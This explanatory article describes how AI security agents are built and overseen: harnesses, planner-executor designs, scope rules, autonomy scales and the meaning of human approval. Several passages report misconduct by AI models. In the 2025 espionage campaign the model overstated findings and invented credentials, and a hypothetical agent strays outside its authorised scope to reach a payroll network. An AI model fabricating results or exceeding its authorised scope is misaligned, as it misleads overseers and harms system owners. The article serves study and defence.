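# Planner-executor and multi-agent designs for AI security agents, and what human approval does and does not guarantee

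## What a security agent is and what its work involves

A security agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools on a security task, such as testing a company's network for weaknesses, repairing a flaw in a program or investigating an alarm. The model only takes in and produces text, so other software has to run the commands, return the results to the model and end the run. The design of that software, including the role it gives people, largely determines what the agent can achieve and what it can damage.

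Researchers use the word "agent" loosely. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and found that some use it for a single model with a few tools and others for a team of models with separate roles. Both fit the definition above. Overall, the reviewers conclude that the field has learned to build agents that act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or behaviour that an outsider can audit.

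### The loop

Security agents use the same basic mechanism as agents that write software. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this mechanism in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt containing the instructions, the task and a description of the available tools. The model responds either with a final message, which ends the turn, or with a tool call, a request for the program to run a command. After a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which may take hundreds of rounds.

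In a security test, the agent might run a command to find which machines on a network respond, and the output would be a list of addresses. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, describe the cycle as action, observation, an updated internal state and the choice of the next action. The agent interacts with the target only through tool calls, as Peng, Li and colleagues point out in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026). A model's proposal to attack a server is only text until a program executes it.

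### Why long runs need summaries

The model keeps nothing from one query to the next. Codex resends the whole history with each query, so the agent can use only the history still in the prompt. The context window limits the prompt's length. It is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one query, counting both input and output.

Suppose that each tool call adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning, command and output. This is modest for security tools, since a single scan can produce pages of output. After *n* calls the prompt holds about 1,000*n* tokens, or 200,000 after 200 calls. The total sent over the run grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. It is about 1,000 × *n*(*n*+1)/2 tokens, or 20 million for 200 calls, although model providers can reuse their computation on the unchanged opening part of the prompt. Anthropic's automatic summarising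 starts by default at 150,000 tokens, according to the company's developer guide *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026). Problems can begin well before any limit, because models recall details less accurately as the text in the window grows, an effect engineers call context rot.

There are several remedies, and a long run may use them all. Compaction replaces the conversation with a summary. Clearing deletes old tool outputs but keeps the record of the calls, which works well when the agent can fetch the data again. The agent can also write notes to a file outside the context window and read them later. Compaction is the most general remedy but also the riskiest, because a summary leaves out details before anyone knows which ones will matter. This affects penetration tests more than most work. Peng and colleagues note that a tester often needs something from the initial reconnaissance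 dozens of steps later. A machine name that seemed trivial at call 10 may be needed at call 90, after a summary written at call 70 has dropped it.

Restrictions can disappear in the same way. Codex sends its standing instructions separately from the conversation, so compaction doesn't affect them. But a restriction that an operator types in halfway through a run is part of the conversation, and it is lost if the summary omits it.

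### The harness

The program that does all this (building prompts, running tools, trimming the history) is the harness. Some papers call it a scaffold, and some use "harness" for software that scores models on tests. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) defines the term strictly. A harness must have a loop, an interface to tools, active management of the context and at least one control mechanism that does not depend on the model following instructions.

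That last condition matters most for security work. Code that refuses any command aimed at the payroll system's addresses meets it, but a prompt telling the model to leave that system alone does not, because it works only if the model complies. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives other examples from programming, such as a list of commands that need a person's confirmation and a list of folders the agent may write to. It also cautions against treating the harness as a neutral wrapper, since developers now train their leading models with particular harnesses. A model's performance in one harness is therefore weak evidence about its performance in another.

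Beyond these essentials, harnesses differ greatly in how many decisions they leave to the agent. Some also separate a planner, which chooses the next task, from an executor, which turns it into tool calls.

### Testing, repair and defence

The work itself falls into three broad areas. The most dramatic is the penetration test, an authorised, simulated attack that looks for weaknesses and shows what an intruder could do with them. The guide by Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is old, but researchers still cite it as a standard description. It divides a test into four phases:

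- **Planning.** The parties agree on goals and rules, and management gives its approval. Nobody touches the target yet.
- **Discovery**, which many testers call reconnaissance. The testers find out which machines exist and what software they run, then compare that software with databases of known vulnerabilities.
- **Attack.** The testers try to exploit the suspected weaknesses. A success confirms the weakness and often gives the testers a foothold or more privileges.
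- **Reporting.** The testers describe the weaknesses, rate the risk and recommend repairs. Logs and interim reports build up throughout the test.

Testers repeatedly return from the attack phase to discovery, because a foothold on one machine reveals others that were invisible from outside. Much of the skill lies in combining minor weaknesses to gain access that none would give alone. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a test can damage the client's systems or put them out of action, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it.

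An agent that finds and fixes flaws in code usually has more information and less opportunity to do harm. It can read the source, follow data through the program, and run a small demonstration to check a suspected flaw. It can then write a repair and run the program's own tests to check that nothing else has broken. If the agent works on a copy, a mistake does little harm until someone installs the repair on a live system.

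For defence, large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches logs and alarms for signs of intrusion. Most alarms are harmless, and triage means finding the ones that are not. An agent can gather the evidence around an alert, connect it with related alerts and draft an account for an analyst. Containment goes further by cutting off a machine or suspending an account to stop an intruder from spreading. Nie and colleagues observe that an agent that summarises alerts has a very different safety profile from one that runs exploits or changes access rules. Mistaken containment can shut down a healthy business system, a more serious harm than the analyst's time wasted by a poor summary.

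### Scope and the rules of engagement

A penetration test may use the same commands as a criminal attack on the same network. The difference is the owner's permission, so testers record it in written rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as "detailed guidelines and constraints established before the start of a security test". The central part of these rules is the scope, meaning the systems and actions that the owner has authorised. A testing action aimed at a system outside the scope is overreach, regardless of the tester's intent or the usefulness of the result.

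Scarfone and colleagues provide a template with places for the authorised addresses and for an "exclude list" of systems that nobody may test. It also covers the hours of testing, the permitted tools and activities, the handling of any data the testers obtain, the conditions for halting the test and the people to call if something breaks. The leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management sign it. Testers should also check that the public addresses on the list belong to the client, since a wrong digit could direct an attack at a stranger. During the test they log each command with its time, target and the tester's name, so that the organisation can later tell its testers' activity from a real intruder's.

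Most of this assumes a reader who understands the purpose behind a rule. A harness can enforce a list of addresses fairly easily, but "stop if the test affects customers" is much harder to turn into code.

### Findings and flags

A finding is a distinct security weakness supported by evidence. Vulnerability scanners, which automatically check machines against catalogues of known flaws, show only that a weakness may exist, so their output alone is not a finding. Scarfone and colleagues warn that scanners have a high rate of false positives, which are reports of weaknesses that are not there. Each false positive takes up someone's time. An agent's report of twenty weaknesses may therefore contain anywhere from zero to twenty findings.

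This makes agents hard to grade, so much research uses capture-the-flag exercises instead. Designers build a deliberately vulnerable system and hide a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful attack can reach it. One line of code can then score the agent by comparing its answer with the true string. An invented flag fails, however confidently the agent presents it. The exercises are also safe and repeatable, since they run in isolation and nobody depends on the system under attack.

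These exercises leave out much of the real job. According to Peng and colleagues, a typical exercise puts one service in one container, a sealed-off software environment, and has a single fixed answer. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that real tests require agents to pick out the vulnerable machines among harmless ones, move from host to host and cope with live defences. The survey adds that a model may have seen a published exercise during training and simply recall the solution. The exercises also reveal little about whether an agent stays within its limits, because the score records only that it obtained the flag and a single container holds little that is out of bounds.

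An open-ended test has no such string, and nobody has a complete list of the target's weaknesses. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), Conde, Mendes and colleagues, most of them at the testing firm Ethiack, propose a way to score such tests. Experts first list the weaknesses they know of. A language model compares each of the agent's reports with that list, and an algorithm then pairs reports with entries so that the agent gets credit for each weakness only once. Experts periodically review the reports that matched nothing.

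That review can change the scores considerably. Suppose the list has eight entries and an agent submits ten reports, six of which match. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 6/10, and its recall, the share of listed weaknesses that it found, is 6/8. An expert then finds that two of the other four reports describe distinct, real weaknesses missing from the list. The list now has ten entries, eight of the reports match, and both scores become 8/10. The agent's work hasn't changed, so the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how thorough the expert review was.

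### A test of four networks

In an invented example, a company has a public-facing network, A, which hosts its website and customer portal. Behind it are two internal networks, B and C, and a payroll network, D. The company hires a testing firm, which uses a security agent. The rules of engagement authorise tests of A, B and C but put D on the exclude list. The test will take about 200 tool calls.

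The harness gives the model its task, the scope and a description of the tools. The model first calls a tool to find which machines in A respond, and the output lists a dozen. The next few calls identify the software on each machine and show that one web server runs an old version of a program. A scanner then reports four possible weaknesses on that server, none of which is confirmed yet.

At about call 15, the model proposes to exploit one of them. Until now the agent has mostly observed, but this action could crash the customer portal. If the exploit works and does no harm, the agent has its first finding, with evidence, and a foothold from which it can see machines in B that were invisible from outside. The agent then starts discovery again from that foothold.

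By call 70 the prompt has become long, and the harness condenses it. At call 90 the agent finds a file on a machine in B that contains the address and login details of another server. That server would be an excellent next target for an intruder, and the test is meant to show what an intruder could do. But the server is in D, and nothing about its address marks it as forbidden. The command to connect also looks much like the one that worked twenty calls earlier.

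The harness might refuse the call automatically, run it immediately, or hold it for a tester who has already answered dozens of requests that day. Which decisions should the model, ordinary code and people each make, and which of them should carry those decisions out? If the tester looks at the request and approves it, what does that approval establish?

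## Automation, autonomy and the place of the human

The tester who reviews the request for call 90 makes one of the many decisions in a run. Other people set the goal and the scope. The model picked this server as the next target, and the harness is ready to connect to it. Product descriptions often call all of this "autonomous", a word that can refer to two different properties.

Automation means a machine carries out steps without a person, while autonomy means the machine decides which steps to take. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, takes the distinction from robotics, where an assembly-line robot that repeats the same weld thousands of times is highly automated but not autonomous. His security example of a tool that is automated but not autonomous is the older kind of vulnerability scanner. An agent can pick the parts of a website that look promising, write its own test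 and interpret the outcome.

Automation and autonomy vary separately. A scanner scheduled to run every night works with nobody present but decides almost nothing. A model can also choose every step of a test while a person carries the steps out by hand. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Beyond Automation* that "automation does not imply autonomy" after surveying 167 people with experience of penetration testing. Their use of models ranged from getting help with a single step to handing over a whole goal.

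Other researchers use the words differently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. By that definition, an agent that only does sums can be highly autonomous if it runs unsupervised in the background. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) say in a footnote that they use "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop. A buyer who reads "autonomous penetration tester" therefore can't tell whether the product chooses its own attacks or just runs without supervision.

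### Five questions

A single scale from manual to autonomous hides these differences. Five questions bring them out:

- **Who sets the goal**, including the scope?
- **Who plans**, choosing the next step and having the last word on it?
- **Who executes** the step?
- **Who checks the results?**
- **Who can stop the run?**

The answer to each may be a person, a model, ordinary code or a mixture, and it may change from one step to the next. In the test of the four networks, the company and the testing firm set the goal. The model plans and the harness executes. The model interprets most of the output, but a tester checks the findings before they go into the report. The tester can halt the run, and so can the harness when the budget of tool calls runs out.

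Approval is a narrow part of planning. The approver can only accept or reject the proposed step, usually without seeing the alternatives that the model did not propose.

These five questions show who makes the decisions, but not how much harm a bad decision could do. The answers could be identical for an agent on a sealed practice machine and one on a hospital's live network. The threat model in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian control could fail, covers more of what determines that harm. It lists five dimensions instead of a single level of autonomy: how long the task lasts, how many kinds of action the agent can take, how open its environment is, how much authority it has, and whether it can create further agents.

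### In the loop and on the loop

In a semi-autonomous system, the agent plans and acts over several steps while a human keeps some of the decisions, such as whether to approve certain steps, accept the results or stop the agent. The term covers systems with different amounts of human control. *Construction and Evaluation of LLM-based agents for Semi-Autonomous penetration testing* (Kobayashi, Fuchi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a system whose models plan the test and write the commands, while a person decides whether each command runs. Mayoral-Vilches applies it to CAI, a framework his own team develops, in which agents plan and act by themselves under a supervisor who contributes strategy in complex situations. CAI's supervisor may let many commands run without deciding on any of them.

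With a human in the loop, an action waits for a human decision, whereas with a human on the loop, actions proceed while a human watches and can stop them. If the human does nothing, the action does not happen in the first case but goes ahead in the second. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch.

Baum and Laux find this break in the middle of a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human objects within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more step, even though silence blocks the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6. If the tester has fallen asleep by call 90, an approval gate keeps the agent out of the payroll server, but a sixty-second veto window lets it in.

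The terms describe a person's relation to a particular decision, so one person can hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, lets the driver override its route, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene. Similarly, a security agent might wait for approval before attempting an exploit, run scans while a tester watches, and interpret the output without supervision.

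This helps clarify a dispute over XBOW, an AI penetration tester that reached the top of a leaderboard for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. XBOW's makers called it "fully autonomous" and said it needed no human input. Mayoral-Vilches objects that the makers' security team reviewed the reports before submission, and he counts any such review as a human in the loop. In Baum and Laux's terms, the review was a gate on submission only. It could keep a false report from reaching a customer, but it came too late to prevent any damage the testing might do.

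Full autonomy means that no human makes any decisions from the start of a run to its end. A human still sets the goal beforehand, but the model or ordinary code answers the other four questions during the run. A person who watches the run and chooses not to intervene is making a decision, so a watched run has a human on the loop. An off-switch doesn't change the run if nobody is attending it.

Some writers also describe a human *over* the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines this as someone who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. This person can improve the next run, but finds out late when a single bad action causes harm.

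### Two published scales

Mayoral-Vilches adapted his scale for security from the levels that the car industry uses for self-driving.

| Level | Name | What the software does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | Nothing |
| 1 | Manual tools | Runs the commands that a person chooses |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Plans, while a person executes |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Plans, scans and exploits in well-defined situations |
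| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Plans, scans, exploits and mitigates, with human oversight |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the same in all conditions, without human intervention |

In mid-2025 he placed the most advanced systems at levels 3 and 4 and called level 5 aspirational. The scale is useful against inflated marketing, but its criterion changes partway up. Levels 2 to 4 differ mainly in how many kinds of work the software covers, while levels 4 and 5 cover the same four kinds and differ in whether a person intervenes and how widely the system works. An agent that tests a network overnight with nobody watching, and has no permission to repair anything, fits none of the levels well because it lacks the mitigation that level 4 requires but has less human involvement than level 4 allows.

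The top level also raises a problem about scope. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) adopts the scale and lists what systems still need to reach level 5, including the ability to adjust the scope without human help as the agent discovers new machines. If the agent can also widen the scope, it is answering the question about the goal as well as the four about the run. If it found the payroll server, it could authorise itself to test it without the owner's permission, which is still needed however skilled the agent is at testing.

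Feng and colleagues base their scale on the role of the user instead. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work, and at level 3 a consultant who advises while the agent leads. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

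This scale usefully separates autonomy from ability. The developer of a very capable agent can still make it consult its user before every action. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the same separation in ExxonMobil's framework, *Separating Capability from Permission*, which has one set of levels for what an agent can do and another for what the organisation allows. They point out that companies already treat employees this way, since a person may be fully able to do a job and still need permission.

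The roles are harder to apply than they look, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI. In a system where one model plans and another executes, the executor could be at level 1, the lowest level of autonomy, because it acts only on the planner's orders. Yet the whole system could run without a human.

The difference between levels 4 and 5 can also be small. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that needs only a simple approval to succeed at a risky task poses similar risks to one that needs none. They also leave open how an agent can reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. At call 90, the model's input shows an ordinary server and a working login, so if the harness relies on the model to decide when to request approval, the tester may never receive a request.

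*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, suggests a more concrete way to define an autonomy level: by which tools the agent may use to read, which it may use to make changes, and which checks it cannot bypass. An outsider can inspect all of these without judging whether a user feels more like a consultant or an approver.

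### Typing every command, or none

A person can carry out every action in a test without making any of the decisions. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran an older version of the testing system PentestGPT in which an operator executed each command the model proposed but did not select actions, correct the model or change the plan. Baum and Laux's causal definition places this operator in the loop, because nothing could happen without them. The stricter definition used here does not, because it requires each action to wait for a human *decision*, and the operator only executed commands.

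The difference lies in the operator's instructions, not the software. If the testing firm tells its employee to type whatever the model proposes, the employee will connect to the payroll server at call 90. If the firm instead tells the employee to compare each address with the exclude list and refuse any match, the employee has a real decision to make, even though the screen and keystrokes are the same. Baum and Laux similarly note that a person who clicks "approve" without judgement is in the loop but provides no oversight.

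The opposite case is an agent that runs all night within a scope that a person set. No person makes decisions during the run, so the agent is fully autonomous by the definition above. But if the harness refuses all calls to network D, a human's earlier decision still constrains every action. Baum and Laux treat limits set in advance as a separate kind of human control, provided that people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. Such limits restrict the range of possible actions but cannot prevent individual mistakes within that range.

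This is the fourth of five levels of permission in Zheng and colleagues' framework, where people set goals and constraints but don't approve individual steps. Zheng and colleagues argue that failures at this level come more often from the design or specification than from errors in execution. For example, the exclude list names the addresses in D, but a backup server in B might hold a copy of the payroll database. An agent that opens the copy has obeyed the list, and whoever assumed that payroll data existed only in D made the mistake. An attentive tester might have stopped the agent there. But the coded refusal works as well at call 200 as at call 1, and no one can promise that a tester will.

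### The espionage campaign of 2025

A real operation shows that the amount of work humans do is a poor measure of how much control they have. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently and that the human operators supplied 10 to 20 percent of the total effort.

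The operators kept the decisions that shaped the campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and decided which data to take and keep. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. In one example from the full account, the model worked for one to four hours and human review took two to ten minutes. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and review took five to twenty minutes. The human share of the combined time in these examples is therefore about 1 to 14 percent.

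Anthropic describes the campaign as the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", and also reports that humans authorised the points of escalation. Both can be true, because humans can make the escalation decisions while AI does most of the work. The percentages would have been about the same if the operators had approved everything without reading it.

The operators also had reason to check the results, since the model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including credentials that did not work. Both the operators and Anthropic could stop the run, and Anthropic banned the operators' accounts.

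The approvals in this case served the attackers. Requiring human approval gives the approver control over the system, but whether that makes anyone else safer depends on what the approver wants.

Later work by the company suggests that the campaign was unusual because of the shift in planning. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The espionage group used 30 catalogued attack techniques, above the median of 16, but several actors the researchers rated low-risk used more. The group stood out because its model linked the stages of an attack and made decisions along the way.

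Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. It says humans "remained in the loop" by setting targets and reviewing the stolen data, which leaves open who, if anyone, approved the actions between those two steps.

"A human was involved" is true of the attackers, the operator who typed PentestGPT's commands and whoever wrote the exclude list, so the phrase is not very informative unless we know which decision the human controlled. The tester at call 90 makes the final decision on a single connection, after the model has already chosen the target and proposed the connection. The tester can use that decision to protect the payroll network only by recognising that the server is in D.

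## Dividing planning from execution

In the simplest harness, one model chooses targets and writes the commands to reach them in a single long conversation. Many security agents instead use a planner to choose the target and an executor to write the command. Researchers introduced this split because early models lost track of long tests. Models have since improved a great deal, so it is unclear how much the split still helps.

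### PentestGPT's task tree

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) first studied why the models of the time failed at penetration testing. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard 13 practice machines, whose solutions they had divided into 182 sub-tasks. Professional testers carried out the models' instructions without correcting them. The most common cause of failure was lost context, where a model lost track of earlier findings. The next most common was faulty commands, some of them for tools that don't exist. The models also focused on their latest finding and seldom went back to older leads.

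PentestGPT divides work like a human team, in which a lead tester keeps the overview and junior testers do the individual jobs. It runs three model sessions, each with its own conversation. The reasoning session holds the plan and picks the next sub-task, the generation session writes the commands for it, and the parsing session condenses the output. In the original version, a person ran the commands.

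The plan is a task tree, which Deng and colleagues define as a pair (*N*, *A*). *N* is a set of nodes, each with exactly one parent except the root, and *A* gives each node its attributes, such as its status or what the test found there. In the test of the four networks, the root might be "test A, B and C". One branch would be the old web server, with "identify the software (done)" and "check the four suspected weaknesses (to do)" beneath it. The model reads and rewrites the tree as an indented list.

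After each result, the reasoning session updates the tree and checks that only the nodes at the ends of branches have changed, since one command's output should not rearrange the whole plan. It then lists the open sub-tasks and picks the most promising, so it considers older leads alongside the newest one. With this design, PentestGPT completed 58.6 percent more sub-tasks than GPT-4 used directly.

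However, the tree is only as reliable as the model that writes it. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) reports that PentestGPT has no function that implements the check on the leaves. Even a working check would not detect a false result recorded in the right place.

### A supervisor, an executor and a controller

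The version of PentestGPT that its developers now maintain needs nobody to type commands. It has two model roles, a supervisor that plans and an executor, and between them a controller made of ordinary program code. PentestGPT's own documentation and Lovelace and colleagues describe the loop as follows:

1. The controller reads the state of the run from a database and opens a fresh session for the supervisor. The supervisor sees a selection of the record: the open tasks, the four most recently closed ones, six recent observations and whatever the open tasks depend on.
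2. The supervisor picks one task or proposes that the run is complete. It may add at most one new task, which it must then pick immediately.
3. The controller checks this decision, including the scope and the task's dependencies, and reserves the task.
4. A fresh executor session receives that one task and the evidence behind it, runs commands and returns a result in a fixed format.
5. The controller compares the reported evidence with the actual output. Only then does it enter the result in the database, and the loop starts again.

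Neither role receives earlier conversation history, so the database is the only memory, and a careless summary cannot erase anything from it. However, the supervisor receives only a selection of the database's contents, and an early observation can drop out of that selection.

To count as evidence, an observation must be an exact, unbroken excerpt from the output of a real command or tool. If the executor paraphrases, the controller can record progress but no evidence. A command that ran and returned an error can support a negative finding, such as "this login does not work", but a failure of the tool itself cannot support any finding. The rule is meant to prevent the kind of fabrication that troubled the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign.

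According to the documentation, a completed task proves only that the executor cited evidence, not that its claim follows from that evidence. Suppose the web server in A reports an old version number, and the executor quotes it exactly and concludes that the server is vulnerable. The administrator may have fixed the flaw without changing the version number. In that case, the quotation still satisfies the rule, and a false finding enters the record. An open-ended test has no flag to compare the result with, so it needs a separate check for each kind of claim.

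The control over scope also has a gap, because the controller checks a task before it starts and the result after it ends, but not the commands in between. Both model roles have full access to tools and files, and the harness logs their individual actions without blocking them. For containment, the developers rely on an isolated environment around the whole system.

Code can also misread a plan. Lovelace and colleagues found that one guard rejected tasks with objectives such as "do not read the flag" because it treated any mention of the action as a request to perform it. They fixed this error, which made the guard too strict, but a guard that matches words can also be too lenient. It might block "map network B and stay away from payroll" but allow a task that identifies the payroll server only by its address.

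Another defect they repaired shows why the roles need different information. They had added notes about areas already examined, which both the supervisor and the executor could read at first. In one task, the executor spent so many of its limited turns looking things up in the notes that it stopped one step short of full control of the machine. They then restricted the notes to the supervisor.

### Lists, trees and graphs

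A planner can store its plan in several forms. The simplest is a to-do list, which shows the remaining tasks but not how they depend on each other. A tree also records the lead that each task came from. But each task in a tree has only one parent, and steps in an attack often depend on several earlier results. For example, connecting to a second machine might require both a foothold on the first and a password from a file somewhere else.

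VulnBot (Kong, Hu et al., 2025) stores its plan as a directed acyclic graph, a set of tasks joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from one task to another means that the first must finish before the second can start, and a task can depend on any number of others. When VulnBot revises the plan, it keeps the completed tasks and sends the failed ones back for fresh analysis.

With the open model Llama 3.1-405B, VulnBot completed 10 of 33 benchmark tasks, while the same model alone completed 3. The improvement can't be attributed to the graph alone, since VulnBot also divides the work among specialised roles and passes summaries between them. Each task in its plans has a label for the type of action. In semi-automatic mode, the system runs the "shell" tasks itself and leaves the "manual" ones to the user. The planning model writes those labels, so it largely determines which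 tasks go to the user.

Instead of having the model write its own plan, Nakano and colleagues built a fixed tree of 30 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and let the model choose only among the permitted next steps. On ten practice machines with 103 sub-tasks, the small model Llama-3-8B completed 71.8 percent with the fixed tree and 13.5 percent with PentestGPT, in which the model writes its own tree. GPT-4 completed 78.6 percent with the fixed tree and 75.7 percent with its own, but used about three times as many queries with its own. These models are now several generations old, but the results suggest that a good structure can make up for planning ability that a model lacks.

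### Planning with preconditions

CheckMate goes further and gives much of the planning to an algorithm. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides a testing system into a planner, an executor and a perceptor, which translates raw output into a form the planner can use. CheckMate's planner uses classical planning, a method much older than language models. It represents the situation as a set of facts *S*, and each action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), and effects, eff(*a*). An action is available when all its preconditions are among the known facts, written pre(*a*) ⊆ *S*. After the action, the planner adds its effects to the known facts, replacing *S* with *S* ∪ eff(*a*).

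In the example, "scan network B from inside" has the precondition "foothold in A". The planner cannot offer that scan at call 15, but it can infer that a successful exploit on the web server would make the scan available. An engineer could also make "the target is in scope" a precondition of every action. The planner would then never offer a connection to D, provided the facts about scope were correct.

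Classical planning normally assumes that the effects of each action are known in advance, but the effects of a scan or an exploit aren't. CheckMate fills in uncertain effects after the action has run. Fixed rules translate structured output into facts, and a language model translates the rest. If the planner finds a complete route to the goal, it follows that route. Otherwise it lists the available actions and a language model picks one. The choice still depends on the model's judgement, but code produces the list, so the model can't skip a step or forget an option. Errors can still enter when the perceptor translates output into facts. The published algorithm also never removes facts, so it would still list a foothold that was lost when a machine restarted.

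Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 containers with known vulnerabilities. It gained an interactive session on the target in 88 percent of attempts. They reported a success rate more than 20 percent above that of Claude Code with the 2025 model Sonnet 4.5, the best existing system they tried. On 20 tasks that both could complete, CheckMate cost $0.68 on average and took under eight minutes, less than half Claude Code's cost and time. When the researchers ran each task three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on about a quarter of the tasks. In one case, CheckMate needed three steps and Claude Code needed 26, including several abandoned scans and half-configured exploits.

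Better planning probably doesn't fully explain CheckMate's advantage, because CheckMate also came with ready-made commands for specialised tools that Claude Code tended to overlook. The researchers tested two partial substitutes, a searchable library of those tools and a structured plan file that Claude Code updated after each command. Both made Claude Code more efficient, but neither matched CheckMate. Each container held a single application, so the experiment provides little evidence about tests that move through several networks.

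### Fixation and over-decomposition

Longer tests reveal two opposite planning failures. Fixation means that an agent keeps varying a tactic that isn't working and never changes its approach. With a budget of 200 calls, it might spend 150 on one server in A. Over-decomposition means that an agent keeps dividing the investigation into smaller pieces and never commits to an attack. It might use the same budget to map A, B and C in detail and finish with no findings.

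Lovelace and colleagues ran the original PentestGPT with the open model Kimi K2.5, and the newer framework with Claude Opus 4.8, on two practice machines, each divided into 14 subtasks. The old system stalled after 7 subtasks on one machine, and after 9 and 7 in two attempts at the other. The new one completed all 14 in every run that counted. The comparison cannot show that the new loop is better, because the model, the harness, the memory and the human's role all changed together. Both machines also have public solutions, which either model may have seen in training.

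The three stalled runs are more informative than the scores, and all of them showed fixation. In one, the agent guessed passwords for about ten rounds although it had already come across the right one without recognising it. Over-decomposition appeared when the researchers tried the newer framework, now with Claude Opus 5, on a machine that required a longer chain of steps. All three runs on that machine used up their 60 planning decisions without gaining a foothold. Each created between 56 and 59 tasks, nearly all for listing and testing possible weaknesses. Two of the final records contained no exploitation task, and the third contained four that failed.

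One explanation is that the supervisor loses track of earlier work. According to PentestGPT's documentation, older work can fall out of the supervisor's view, so that the supervisor orders it again. Lovelace and colleagues tested this explanation by giving both systems a lasting record of what they had already examined, and it improved neither system's outcomes. In the old system, which they tested with the record on only one easy machine, it nearly tripled the reasoning time per round. In the new system, the record had no repetition to prevent, because the supervisor never ordered the same task twice even without it. This was also true on the longer machine, where the supervisor kept subdividing the work and the agent returned to the same two services 20 to 25 times per run, with a different objective each time.

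Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), however, report in *From Capabilities to Performance* that adding shared memory, adaptive planning and monitoring significantly improved modular agents, particularly in complex, multi-step tests. The two sets of results are compatible if memory helps only when an agent is losing information. The short machines in Lovelace and colleagues' controlled trials never created that problem, and the researchers ran the long machine without the extra record.

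### Estimating when to give up

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that agents lack the sense of difficulty that leads an experienced tester to move on after five failed exploits. They read the records of 200 failed runs by five systems. In 42 percent, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, for instance when it had the right idea but wrote a faulty command. In the other 58 percent, it had what it needed but forgot results, committed to an approach too early or explored without end.

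Their system, PentestGPT v2, is a different design from the supervisor and controller above despite its name. It scores each branch of its attack tree for difficulty:

difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

*H* is the model's estimate of the steps remaining, scaled from 0 to 1 against the other branches. It is scaled this way because the model ranks branches fairly well but misjudges the number of steps by about four on average. *E* is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for a working login. *C* is the share of the context window in use, and *S* is the success rate on the branch so far. If a branch scores above 0.6, the agent gathers more information. If it scores below 0.3, the agent attempts an exploit, and in between the model decides. If a branch still scores above 0.8 after three attempts, the system drops it.

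For the web server at call 15, *H* = 0.2, *C* = 0.1 and *S* = 0.5. If the only evidence is a version number that matches a known flaw, *E* is 0.5 and the difficulty is 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.33, so the model decides. If a further test confirms the flaw, *E* rises to 0.8, the difficulty falls to 0.24, and the agent goes ahead. A branch with the longest route, the weakest evidence and no successes scores only 0.71 before *C* is added. It can pass 0.8 only when the context window is more than 45 percent full, so the decision to give up oddly depends in part on how full the window is.

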